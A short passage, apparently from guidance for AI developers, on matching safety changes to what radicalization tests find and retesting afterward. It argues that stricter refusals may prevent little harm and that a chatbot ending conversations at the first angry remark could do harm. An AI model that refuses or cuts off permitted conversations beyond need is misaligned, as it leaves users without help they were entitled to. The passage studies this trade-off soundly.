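The developer should also choose changes that fit what the test found. If conversations raise violent intentions but pamphlets don't, blocking pamphlets won't solve the problem. If AI-written text has no more effect than human-written text, stricter refusals will prevent little radicalization where human-made propaganda is plentiful. If conversations reduce support for violence, a chatbot that ends them at the first angry remark could do harm. After any change, the developer should repeat the comparison with the new version.
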